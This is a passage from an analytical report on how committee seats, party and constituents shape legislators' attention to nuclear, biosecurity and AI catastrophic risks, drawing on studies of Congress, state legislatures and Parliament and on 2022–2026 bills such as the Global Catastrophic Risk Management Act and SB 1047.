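If a seat had no effect and farming enthusiasts were simply more likely to join the Agriculture Committee, its reluctant members should have written few farm bills, and enthusiasts who missed out on a seat should have written as many as those who got one. Miler found neither pattern. Comparing committee members with all other legislators could not have ruled out this selection effect.

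Interest still mattered. In the first term, members who had asked for a seat sponsored more relevant bills than those who had not, and the others caught up only later. Bills from members who had asked were also more likely to pass the House. *The Legislative Matching Game* (2019) similarly found that, in the lower chambers of 12 states, a match between legislators' priorities and their committees affected how well they could move their bills.

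One explanation is that staff can do much of the drafting, but the sponsor has to spend months persuading colleagues to pass the bill. A member who happened to be placed on a health committee might well introduce a bill on screening DNA orders and then not push for its passage. On this evidence, a committee seat may be enough to get a bill on a neglected risk introduced, but not enough to get it passed.

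The study's comparison is imperfect because leaders do not assign seats at random. They consider regional balance, members' wishes and how safe their districts are. Jenkins found in *Paying to Play* that members who gave more money to the party and its candidates got the seats they requested sooner. If leaders also favoured the most energetic applicants, those who missed out would have written fewer bills anyway, and the twofold gap would exaggerate the effect of the seat.

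A request list is also an imperfect record of interest. A member who cares about farming might leave Agriculture off the list to improve their chance of a more powerful committee, and leaders might then assign them to Agriculture because it suits their district. Some of the catching up could have happened because reluctant members who disliked their committees moved to others after a term, leaving behind those who had grown to like the subject.

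The data also end in 2000, and Miler notes that committees have since lost power in a more partisan Congress. In *Lawmaking Behind Closed Doors*, Pellaton (2024) analysed about 8,000 bills that 253 California state legislators wrote between 2011 and 2020 in eight fields, including health and agriculture. Legislators who had both worked in a field and sat on its committee wrote four times as many bills in it as those who had done neither, 2.5 times as many as those who had only sat on the committee, and 2.8 times as many as those who had only worked in the field.

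Those ratios imply that a seat alone multiplies a legislator's bills by about 1.6 and a career alone by about 1.4. If the two effects were independent, having both would multiply bills by about 2.3, but the actual figure is four. Expertise and a seat seem to reinforce each other, perhaps because experts outside the committee expect the committee to ignore their bills. That could matter a great deal for AI, where few legislators have either.

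Pellaton's figures are still correlations. Previous careers were the best predictor of who got which seat, so the experts on a committee may also have been the members most interested in its subject. The eight fields did not include technology or defence, and health is the only one closely related to a catastrophic risk.

Members who write more bills on a subject after gaining a committee seat have not necessarily come to care more about it. If a seat does create interest, members should keep working on the subject after they lose the seat. Grimmer and Powell (2013), in *Congressmen in Exile*, found that members who involuntarily lost seats they valued turned their attention to their districts. This suggests that the seats had supported their work in Washington rather than given them a lasting interest in the subject. Some may have cared as much as before but needed to spend more time on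 re-election.

Arkansas offers a fairer way to study committee seats, because its state legislators choose them in random order. Broockman and Butler (2015) used this random order in *Do Better Committee Assignments Meaningfully Benefit Legislators?* to measure what legislators gain from getting the seats they prefer, and found at most limited rewards. The same method could help show whether a seat on a technology committee leads a legislator to work more on AI years later, after moving to another committee.

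### Where the three risks belong in Congress

Congress has fairly settled committee jurisdiction over nuclear weapons, but it splits biosecurity and AI among many committees. The table lists the main committees. The Appropriations committees also control the money for all three areas.

| Risk | Main Senate committees | Main House committees |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Armed Services; Foreign Relations (treaties) | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs |
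| Biosecurity | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions; Agriculture; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Energy and Commerce; Agriculture; Homeland Security; Science |
| AI risk | Commerce; Judiciary; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; Armed Services (military AI) | Energy and Commerce; Science; Judiciary; Armed Services (military AI) |

The Armed Services committees write a defence bill every year, and each has a subcommittee for nuclear forces. Members who join one of these subcommittees have to learn something about warheads and missiles, whatever their reason for joining. From 1946 to 1977, control was even more concentrated in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and handled both weapons and civilian reactors. It is the model for Elissa Slotkin's proposed committee on AI. A permanent committee ensures that some members work on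 a subject, but they may not work on its dangers. The Joint Committee became a powerful promoter of the industry it oversaw.

The health committees write most of the law on preparing for pandemics, but other committees also hold hearings on biosecurity. On 16 September 2026, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held one on balancing biotechnology innovation with biosecurity (House Science Committee, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, 2026). In 2010, the Graham-Talent commission gave Congress an F for failing to reform this kind of scattered oversight.

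A lawmaker's progress on AI can depend on having the right committee seat. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write the federal AI standards office into law. Obernolte sits on that committee and on Energy and Commerce. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal held their AI hearings through a Judiciary subcommittee, but neither sits on the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a rival bill. In September they could only demand a vote on their own bill.

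Splitting an issue into narrower ones also weakens the effect that Miler found, because a committee seat can make a member much more active overall while adding few bills on a risk that is a small part of the committee's work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a seat raises a member's output from one bill to two across the committee's whole field. If one defence bill in ten concerned nuclear weapons, ten more members on Armed Services would produce one extra nuclear bill. If one health bill in fifty concerned pandemics, one extra pandemic bill would require fifty more members on the health committee.

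The split helps a determined lawmaker, who can try a second committee if the first chair isn't interested, but it also lets every chair assume another committee is dealing with the problem.

### The Peters and Portman bill

In June 2022, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a bill that covered all three risks. Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Portman, of Ohio, was its senior Republican.

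The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) required the president to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government. Within a year, the president would have to report expert estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe over the next 30 years from threats including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The president would also report on whether the government could keep functioning after a catastrophe, and write a strategy for supplying the population with food, water and shelter. The strategy had to assume that power, transport and communications had failed and that the armed forces were too busy to help. A national exercise would then test the strategy.

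The bill moved quickly. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 3 August, with ten of its 14 members present, according to the committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). By 11 October, a senator had offered a package of the committee's bills, including a revised version of this one, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022). Congress almost always passes the defence bill, which became law that year on 23 December and included a version of the Act.

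The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, is weaker than the original bill. The bill would have created a new committee of officials, but under the law the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment with other departments. FAS's *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* had backed the bill as a way to create an interagency task force. The law also drops the report on whether the government could keep functioning. But it keeps the 30-year risk estimates and the strategy for helping the population, and requires a new assessment every ten years.

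Peters and Portman's committee seats explain much about the bill. They led the committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, so planning for disasters was already part of their job. They had experienced staff to draft the text, Peters could put it on the committee's agenda, and they could pass it as part of the defence bill without separate floor time. Their bill also called for plans and reports rather than new restrictions, so few people had reason to oppose it.

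But every leader of that committee had the same seat, and leaders can use it for almost anything, from border security to the postal service. Portman had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which suggests that his interest did not come from the bill. He was not trying to win votes, since he had announced in January 2021 that he would retire, and Peters was not due to face voters until 2026. Most plausibly, the senators chose this subject because it interested them, and the seat let them pass a law on it within six months.

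### After Portman

Portman left the Senate in January 2023, but the law still required the assessment by that December. The department published it about ten months late, two weeks before Pielke (2024) discussed its findings in *Global Existential Risks*. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, wrote the assessment for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and states that its results do not necessarily reflect official policy.

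So a legal deadline can produce work on a risk after one of its champions has left, but it doesn't make anyone in Congress read the result. The law requires the assessment to go to both Armed Services committees, the Senate homeland security committee and the House Transportation Committee, which oversees FEMA. The main committees for public health and for AI are not on the list. The next assessment is not due until December 2033.

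Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, succeeded Portman as the committee's senior Republican and became chair in January 2025. Paul, an eye doctor, has concentrated on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more infectious or deadlier. He has proposed a board that could block federal funding for high-risk experiments. In July 2026 he called a hearing to question Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease official during Covid-19, about such funding (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rand Paul to 'confront' Fauci with hearing on gain-of-function funding*). Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions (Associated Press, 2026, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*).

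This counts as attention to biosecurity, since a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. But Paul's interest in the research began before he had the chair. CBS News' *What Fauci has said about COVID origins and gain-of-function research* describes years of tension between the two men over the subject. The chair gave Paul the power to call Fauci as a witness. The change from Portman to Paul suggests that a committee's field limits which risks its leaders can easily take up, and that leaders choose among those risks according to their own interests.

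Other members of the committee have since worked on AI risk. Hawley, Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, all attended the meeting that approved the 2022 bill. Romney and Hassan were among the five senators behind the December 2024 bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and Hawley introduced S.2938 the following year. That may be a coincidence. If one senator in eight has helped introduce a bill on AI risk, a random group of ten senators would include three or more who had done so about 12% of the time.

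Peters did not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves the Senate in January 2027. After that, neither of the bill's original sponsors will be in the Senate to ask what the government did with the assessment.

### Select committees and voluntary groups

Reluctant members are harder to find in the House of Commons. Select committees there examine the work of government departments. Since 2010, MPs have elected committee chairs in a vote of the whole House and most other members in votes within each party. MPs usually have to put their own names forward, so comparing committee members with other MPs will mix the effect of the seat with the interest that led members to stand.

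A select committee seat also brings less power over legislation. Select committees have staff, call witnesses and publish reports to which the government normally replies, but temporary committees consider the details of most bills. An MP on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee can learn a great deal about AI, but the seat gives them no say over whether an AI bill advances. It is therefore more likely to affect their questions and speeches than the law.

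The House of Lords' closest equivalent to the Peters and Portman bill was a temporary committee on risk assessment and planning, which reported on extreme risks in December 2021 and then closed. One member, the astronomer Martin Rees, had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk in 2012, so his interest clearly came before the seat. Because the committee was temporary, no later peer could take over a seat and learn the subject without having set out to.

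Caucuses in Congress and all-party parliamentary groups in Britain depend even more on existing interest. Any legislator can usually join, and no leader assigns reluctant members. These groups can introduce members to experts and to each other, but they seldom have much staff. Membership is a useful sign that a legislator cares about a risk, but a committee seat does much more to help them act on it.

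The new House AI caucus could help separate the two effects, because all 29 founders have shown at least some interest in AI safety. Some founders sit on committees that handle AI, while others, such as Don Beyer of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, do not. A researcher could compare how many AI bills each group introduces in the next Congress. The comparison would work best if it included only committee members who got their seats before they showed any interest in AI, since the others may have sought their seats because of that interest.

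## How far does party decide who attends to these risks?

Party makes a modest difference to which lawmakers raise AI risk, a larger difference to how they describe it, and the clearest difference to which laws they want. The gap in who raises it looks wider in the House AI caucus, where 21 of the 29 founders are Democrats.

### Who raises the subject

About 10% of House Democrats were founding members of the caucus, compared with just under 4% of House Republicans. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but earlier interest in AI was a better guide than party, since a third of the members of the 2024 AI task force joined. The caucus launched on 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the House from January. Democrats therefore also had a reason to join that had little to do with AI, because any bill the caucus endorsed in the new Congress would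 go to a Democratic committee chair.

Six Republicans, five Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, led the main proposals on AI risk in 2026. This even split probably overstates how balanced interest is between the parties, because a sponsor who wants a bill to pass usually looks for a partner in the other party.

A wider count gives a similar result. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes journalist Anusha Mathur's attempt in June 2026 to classify all 535 members by their bills and public statements. Mathur found enough material to classify 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, or roughly 52% of the Democrats in Congress and 44% of the Republicans.

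Party differences are even smaller in parliaments elsewhere. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the British and American lower houses, between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among the speeches that did, a language model identified 5,317 about AI and work. Liberal parties raised AI and work most often, and green and radical-left parties least, but the estimates overlapped so much that no group of parties clearly led. The study shows that a new technology can become a subject of debate without one side dominating it, but because it covers jobs rather than catastrophe, it doesn't show that this has happened with AI risk.

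In US state legislatures, party seems to affect whether AI bills pass more than whether they are introduced. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States where Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, though the evidence is weak. They were no more likely to introduce an AI bill. A legislature's average ideology predicted neither introduction nor adoption. However, states that voted more heavily for Donald Trump introduced fewer AI bills, which points to a political difference in attention.

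### How they describe the danger

Party differences become much larger once members of parliament start talking about AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that, among speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat. Of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% described an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

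The radical right's optimism is surprising, because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Politicians from these parties talk mostly about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Parties seem to fit a new subject into arguments they already make, even when their voters might have reason to worry.

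If catastrophic risk works the same way, each party should describe the version that suits it. Congress shows some signs of this. Ted Cruz wanted a bill about biological and nuclear threats, which fits a Republican concern with national security. Sanders, in a video that NOTUS quotes, said the question about AI is "WHO controls it & for what purpose", which fits his long campaign against corporate power. Both are talking about dangerous AI, but a law that addressed one senator's concern might do little about the other's.

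General attitudes to AI in Congress now follow party fairly closely. Mathur classed nearly 70% of the Republicans in the NOTUS database as positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical, with fewer than 15% of each party on the opposite side. Mathur admits the method was subjective, and "critical" covers worries about children, jobs and electricity bills as well as catastrophe. The members' reactions may be more informative. When Mathur asked them to check their labels, about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after anxious messages from their staff. Republicans were apparently surer of where their party stood, since only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

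These positions are also recent. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, the researcher Heonuk Ha discussed a study of AI bills in Congress that found Democrats were more active than Republicans and more positive about promoting AI. If the parties can switch positions within a few years, a fixed difference in their values can't fully explain those positions.

Before ChatGPT, state legislators in the two parties described AI's risks in much the same way. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. By early 2022, 129 legislators from 44 states had replied, a response rate of about 2%. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. Of all respondents, 65% wanted to start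 regulating at once, with no significant difference between the parties.

The survey can't show that party has no effect on attention, because legislators who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't. It also included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the measured gap of 6 points is compatible with a true gap of 22 points, or with Republicans being the more worried party.

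The parties differed most on autonomous weapons, the use of AI in the survey closest to catastrophic risk, where 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Police use of AI had the next widest gap of the five uses surveyed, at 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans. The parties barely differed on self-driving cars, which neither had adopted as a cause. Legislators' answers may partly reflect settled views about the armed forces and the police, and not only their views about AI.

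### Which remedy they accept

Although these legislators agreed on the need to regulate AI, the parties differed on what form regulation should take. Among Democrats, 67% wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted government to monitor and encourage companies without binding rules, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more staff and expertise in AI. The sample was small, but these gaps are too large to dismiss as chance.

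*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) similarly found, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, that local officials from the two parties disagreed more about policy than about AI's effects. Republicans were less willing to support regulation, including safety policies, although by 2023 most favoured some government regulation.

Party also affected whose advice legislators valued. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and gave more weight to members of the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies such as the United Nations.

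The parties no longer differed over academics on narrower questions. On ethical and social issues, both parties on average put academics and think tanks second, and on security and economic competition both put them third. A university scientist may therefore be a safer choice than a company or a UN agency to brief legislators from both parties on AI risk. But the survey measured only whom legislators said they would listen to, and none of its questions were about extinction.

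Jacobson and colleagues use these answers and four state laws to identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight. The first is how a bill's supporters define the problem, since "nobody can see how this program works" divides legislators less than "this program is racist". The second is the remedy, because a duty to tell people about AI is easier for Republicans to accept than a duty to report data to a state agency. The third is who testifies. The fourth is the policy field the bill falls under, such as policing or education, where the parties may already be divided. Advocates can choose the most favorable field for their bill, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping".

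A bill in Idaho shows how such choices can win votes. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, introduced a bill on software that courts use to judge whether to release defendants before trial. The original text required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned of racial discrimination. One colleague denied that the problem existed, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called it theoretical and said that cash bail was the real injustice. Chaney then changed his argument, telling the committee that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators then removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept public access to the data, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

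The new argument doesn't fully explain the result, because the remedy became weaker at the same time. The bill also had a powerful backer in the American Bail Coalition, which helped draft it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail, and they lose business when courts release people without bail. This meant that Republicans who usually listen to industry were being asked by an industry to regulate.

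In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law making employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurers opposed it and civil rights groups supported it. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition by schools and the police won some Republican votes. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

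All four cases became law, so they cannot show how often party conflict stops a bill from passing. None involved catastrophic risk, and their remedies were mild. Still, supporters of a bill on screening DNA orders could face the same choices. They could present it as protection from terrorists, control of reckless laboratories or a public health measure, and each version would attract different allies.

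Recorded votes point in the same direction, though Parinandi and colleagues worked from the same national list of state bills, so their study is not fully independent. They collected more than 1,700 individual votes on 32 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to vote for bills to protect consumers, but their estimated chance of voting yes was still 84%, compared with 99.8% for Democrats. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the study found no clear party difference. It covers only bills that reached a final vote, which usually pass, and leaves out those that died in committee, on which the parties may have disagreed more.

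Parinandi and colleagues also found that votes on AI started out less partisan than votes on other subjects and became more partisan by 2022. The measure behind this result is less certain than the vote-by-vote comparison because its formula, as printed, gives a perfect party-line vote the same score as a unanimous one. This is probably a misprint.

### Mixed signals on AI risk

A party cue is a signal from party leaders or allies about which side of an issue the party is on. Lawmakers can't study every bill, so a clear cue saves them work, and ignoring it can hurt their standing. On AI, leaders have signaled several different positions.

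In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill 215 to 214, with no Democratic support. It included a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a revolt led by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*.

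Neither vote measures what members thought about AI. The House vote was mainly about the budget. By the time of the Senate vote, so many people had condemned the ban that, as NOTUS suggests, Senate Republicans had almost no choice but to oppose it. Party appears to explain everything about the House vote but nothing about the Senate vote, so a researcher who had only one of them would misjudge how much party matters.

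President Trump has given Republicans the clearest cue. Vince Fong, a California Republican, told NOTUS that the president was the strongest voice on why America needs to lead in AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". But in June 2026 Trump also signed an order that added some oversight of AI companies. Three months later, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. A loyal Republican could cite this record to justify opposing most AI rules or accepting a few.

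Prominent Republicans have also gone against the cue. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relays a Politico report that Josh Hawley's campaign against AI companies has exposed a split with the president. On 30 September, Cruz blocked a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The same week, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had stopped an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. One objection stops a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, so neither episode is evidence of what the other Republicans wanted.

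Leaders have disagreed mostly about remedies. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the Senate negotiators differed over how far a law should go. When the talks stalled in late September, Cruz told Everett and Gold that he still wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation but members were divided within both parties.

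The House bill on AI risk has had a similar problem. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package. A member can support the act's audits and transparency reports without accepting the rest of the package.

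When both parties already accept that a problem exists, even a detailed remedy can win support from each. Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, lead a bill that would require AI companies to offer accounts that let parents control their children's use of chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) lists one more senator from each party as a cosponsor. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reports that state legislators are less divided than Congress, and quotes a political scientist who says big technology companies have "scrambled" the usual alignments.

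None of these studies isolates party's effect on votes or cosponsorship for AI risk, but two state bills offer rough evidence. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, before it was widely known. By August it was the most famous AI bill in the country, and amendments had weakened it. The Senate approved the weaker version 30 to 9, largely along party lines. The amendments should have attracted more Republicans, so publicity is the likelier cause of the party split.

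The larger fight over SB 1047 was among Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that drew less national attention, passed the state Senate 58 to 1 in June 2025, so most of the chamber's Republicans voted for it.

### Biosecurity after Covid-19

On biosecurity, the parties did settle on different sides. In January 2019 the House voted 401 to 17 to renew the country's main pandemic preparedness law. When the law came up for renewal again in July 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a new version on party lines. The immediate dispute was over drug shortages, but by then the parties had spent three years fighting over masks, vaccines and school closures. Many states with Republican legislatures had also passed laws limiting what health officials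 could do in an emergency.

Attention to the pandemic stayed high when Republicans took control of the House in 2023, but its subject changed. The House had set up a select subcommittee on the coronavirus in 2020, under Democratic control, and it concentrated on the Trump administration's handling of the outbreak and on fraud in relief programmes. Republicans kept the subcommittee but turned it towards the virus's origin, vaccine mandates and the work of Anthony Fauci.

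Republicans came to treat pandemics mainly as a problem of dangerous laboratories and officials who hid the truth, while Democrats focused mainly on weak, underfunded public health agencies. A serious biosecurity policy would deal with laboratory accidents as well as hospitals and vaccines. But a Republican who wants to fund the health agencies now has to defend institutions that many Republican voters distrust, and a Democrat who wants tighter control of risky experiments may seem to endorse attacks on Anthony Fauci.

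The parties did not split over every part of biosecurity. In the same month as the party-line committee vote, Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced their two bills on AI and biosecurity, and a Senate committee approved its own renewal of the preparedness law by 17 votes to 3. New technical dangers, such as AI that helps design pathogens, were not yet associated with lockdowns, so they may be the easiest part of biosecurity for a lawmaker to take up without choosing a side.

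Covid-19 alone can't prove that prominence causes partisanship. It arrived in an election year, under a divisive president, and required governments to restrict daily life. The anthrax letters were just as prominent in 2001, yet the Bioterrorism Act passed with almost no opposition. That law mostly provided money and tightened controls on dangerous germs, so it placed few demands on ordinary voters.

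### When party outweighs personal factors

The cases suggest that party matters most when an issue is prominent and the remedy is concrete, but there are exceptions in both directions.

| Case | Prominence | Remedy | How the parties divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Senate committee, 2022 | Low | Risk estimates and plans | Approved by voice vote |
| Idaho court software law, 2019 | Low | Public access to data | Unanimous |
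| Colorado insurance law, 2021 | Low | Insurers test for discrimination | Party line |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate, 2025 | Moderate | Safety duties for AI developers | 58 to 1 |
| California SB 1047, Senate, August 2024 | High | Safety duties for AI developers | Largely party line |
| Pandemic law renewal, House committee, 2023 | High | Powers and money for health agencies | Party line |
| Removal of the ban on state AI laws, US Senate, 2025 | High | States keep their powers | 99 to 1 |

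The Colorado insurance bill divided the parties even though it was obscure, because it involved racial discrimination and business regulation, on which they already disagreed. The Senate united against the more prominent ban on state AI laws because both Republicans who defend states' rights and Democrats who want regulation objected to it. A prominent issue with a concrete remedy is therefore likely to split the parties only if the remedy involves something they already disagree about. Most serious proposals on AI risk do, since they give the federal government new power over companies.

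In the illustrative rule, a party cue mainly changes S, a member's standing among colleagues. The member with a strong conviction gained 9 points from the DNA bill at a cost of 8. If party leaders opposed the bill and S fell from 1 to −1, the gain would fall to 7 and the member would drop the bill. The trained biologist would drop it too, because the gain would fall from 5 to 3, below the cost of 4. While an issue is obscure, leaders have no position to enforce, and differences in conviction and expertise decide who acts.

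Party should therefore outweigh personal factors first in votes on a well-known bill, then in cosponsorship, and last in the less visible work of asking questions, pressing agencies and drafting. A member can also avoid conflict with the party by choosing a remedy it will tolerate, as Obernolte may have done with transparency reports. A study that measured only votes would not distinguish such a member from other loyal Republicans.

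The best evidence of personal motivation comes from members who keep working on a risk after their leaders have turned against such work. Hawley's continued campaign against AI companies is hard to explain as an attempt to please the president, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour government refused to support. But lawmakers who defy their party leaders may be responding to voters rather than acting on their own convictions.

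## Do voters and campaign money set lawmakers' priorities?

Two studies of bills in Congress seem to disagree about whether voters influence their representatives' attention. Waggoner (2019), in *Do Constituents Influence Issue-Specific Bill Sponsorship?*, found no consistent link between district voters' main worries and the subjects of their representative's bills. MacKenzie and Finocchiaro (2024), in *Grist for the Hill*, found that constituency concerns affected which bills House members introduced.

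### Opinions and jobs

Waggoner studied the five Congresses from 2005 to 2014 and found that representatives did not reliably sponsor more bills on a problem, such as the environment, when more of their voters named it the most important problem facing the country. National polls often ask Americans this question, but none reaches enough people in each of the 435 districts. Waggoner therefore estimated how different kinds of people answered it, and used each district's make-up to work out how its voters would probably answer.

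Local employment was a better predictor of which bills members sponsored. On three of the four issues Waggoner tested, members whose districts had more workers in an industry were more likely to sponsor bills on the related issue. In a summary of the work, *Do constituents influence the work of legislators?*, Waggoner concludes that committee seats and local employment influence sponsorship most.

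MacKenzie and Finocchiaro counted bills that House members introduced between 1881 and 1931. A district's concerns directly increased the number of related bills its member introduced. They also influenced which committees members joined, and members then wrote bills in their committee's field.

The two studies hardly conflict, because only Waggoner tested voters' stated opinions. Scientific opinion polls did not exist until the mid-1930s, so MacKenzie and Finocchiaro must have inferred constituency concerns from facts about the districts. Waggoner's employment figures are the closest modern equivalent to those facts, and they also predicted bills.

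Waggoner's finding about opinion is also less certain than the finding about jobs. The estimates are approximate, which would hide a weak relationship, and the tests of opinion and employment covered different years. The poll question lets people name only one main worry, so in 2008 someone who feared a pandemic but had just lost their job would probably have named the economy. The question is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe, but a reasonable guide to what might decide their vote.

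If jobs matter more than voters' opinions, AI companies should draw local legislators' attention to AI, much as missile bases draw it to nuclear weapons. But jobs don't determine what position those legislators take. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Scott Wiener, who represented the city in the state Senate, wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, although she represented most of the same voters in Congress.

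### Who turns to an issue first

*Bottom Up?* (2026) used more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to trace whose attention to a subject shifted before state legislators' did. Legislators' attention followed that of the public in their own states, especially partisans who paid close attention to state politics, and that of members of Congress. State news media had a moderate influence, while Presidents Trump and Biden and national outlets such as CNN had no substantial influence, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), an account from CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study.

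If the same holds for AI risk, a small group of politically active voters may influence a state legislator more than a large majority in a poll. Congress's surge of interest in September 2026 should also spread to state legislators, at least in what they post.

One study, Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), looked at AI specifically. It collected about 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress. Together, members posted about 6.7 of these messages a week. In weeks when the number of public messages was one standard deviation higher, they posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. Higher congressional posting was associated with only about 2% more public messages. A second model, which tested whether public attention predicted congressional attention in later weeks, also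 suggested that public attention came first.

Schiff then separated messages about innovation from those about ethics, such as bias, inequality and safety. A similar rise in public messages about innovation was associated with 20% more congressional messages on that theme. For ethics, the increase was 13%, which could be due to chance. Schiff concludes that members may listen to the public only when it discusses AI's economic side.

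The estimates are too imprecise to support such a sharp contrast. Judging by the significance levels Schiff reports, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 4% and 36% for innovation and between −5% and 31% for ethics, so the two could easily be equal. The overall trends are stronger evidence that this public did not lead on ethics. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half in three years, while its share of public messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%.

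People who post with "#AI" are also not typical voters. Schiff notes that Barberá and colleagues, who studied 100 policy topics, found that the general public did not lead Congress. Both results could be right if members follow the minority who care about a subject and ignore everyone else. Schiff acknowledges that a news story could also have prompted both groups in the same week. Congress gave AI very little attention, with 1,477 messages in three years, or fewer than three per seat.

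### Mass shootings and gun votes

A disaster in a legislator's own district should create more pressure than a social media campaign. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) scored 14,585 state legislators on their gun votes between 2011 and 2022. They compared 90 legislators whose districts had suffered one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts had none, before and after the attacks.

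The average change was close to zero. The study rules out an average change of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between legislators. School shootings and the deadliest attacks made no clear difference either.

One case shows why a comparison group matters. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, the town's Republican state senator, John McKinney, helped pass a strict gun law. His score moved sharply towards gun control, but nearly all of the change was already in his 2012 score, so the shooting can hardly explain it. Chen and Kappelman found that shifts this large were just as common among legislators whose districts had no shooting.

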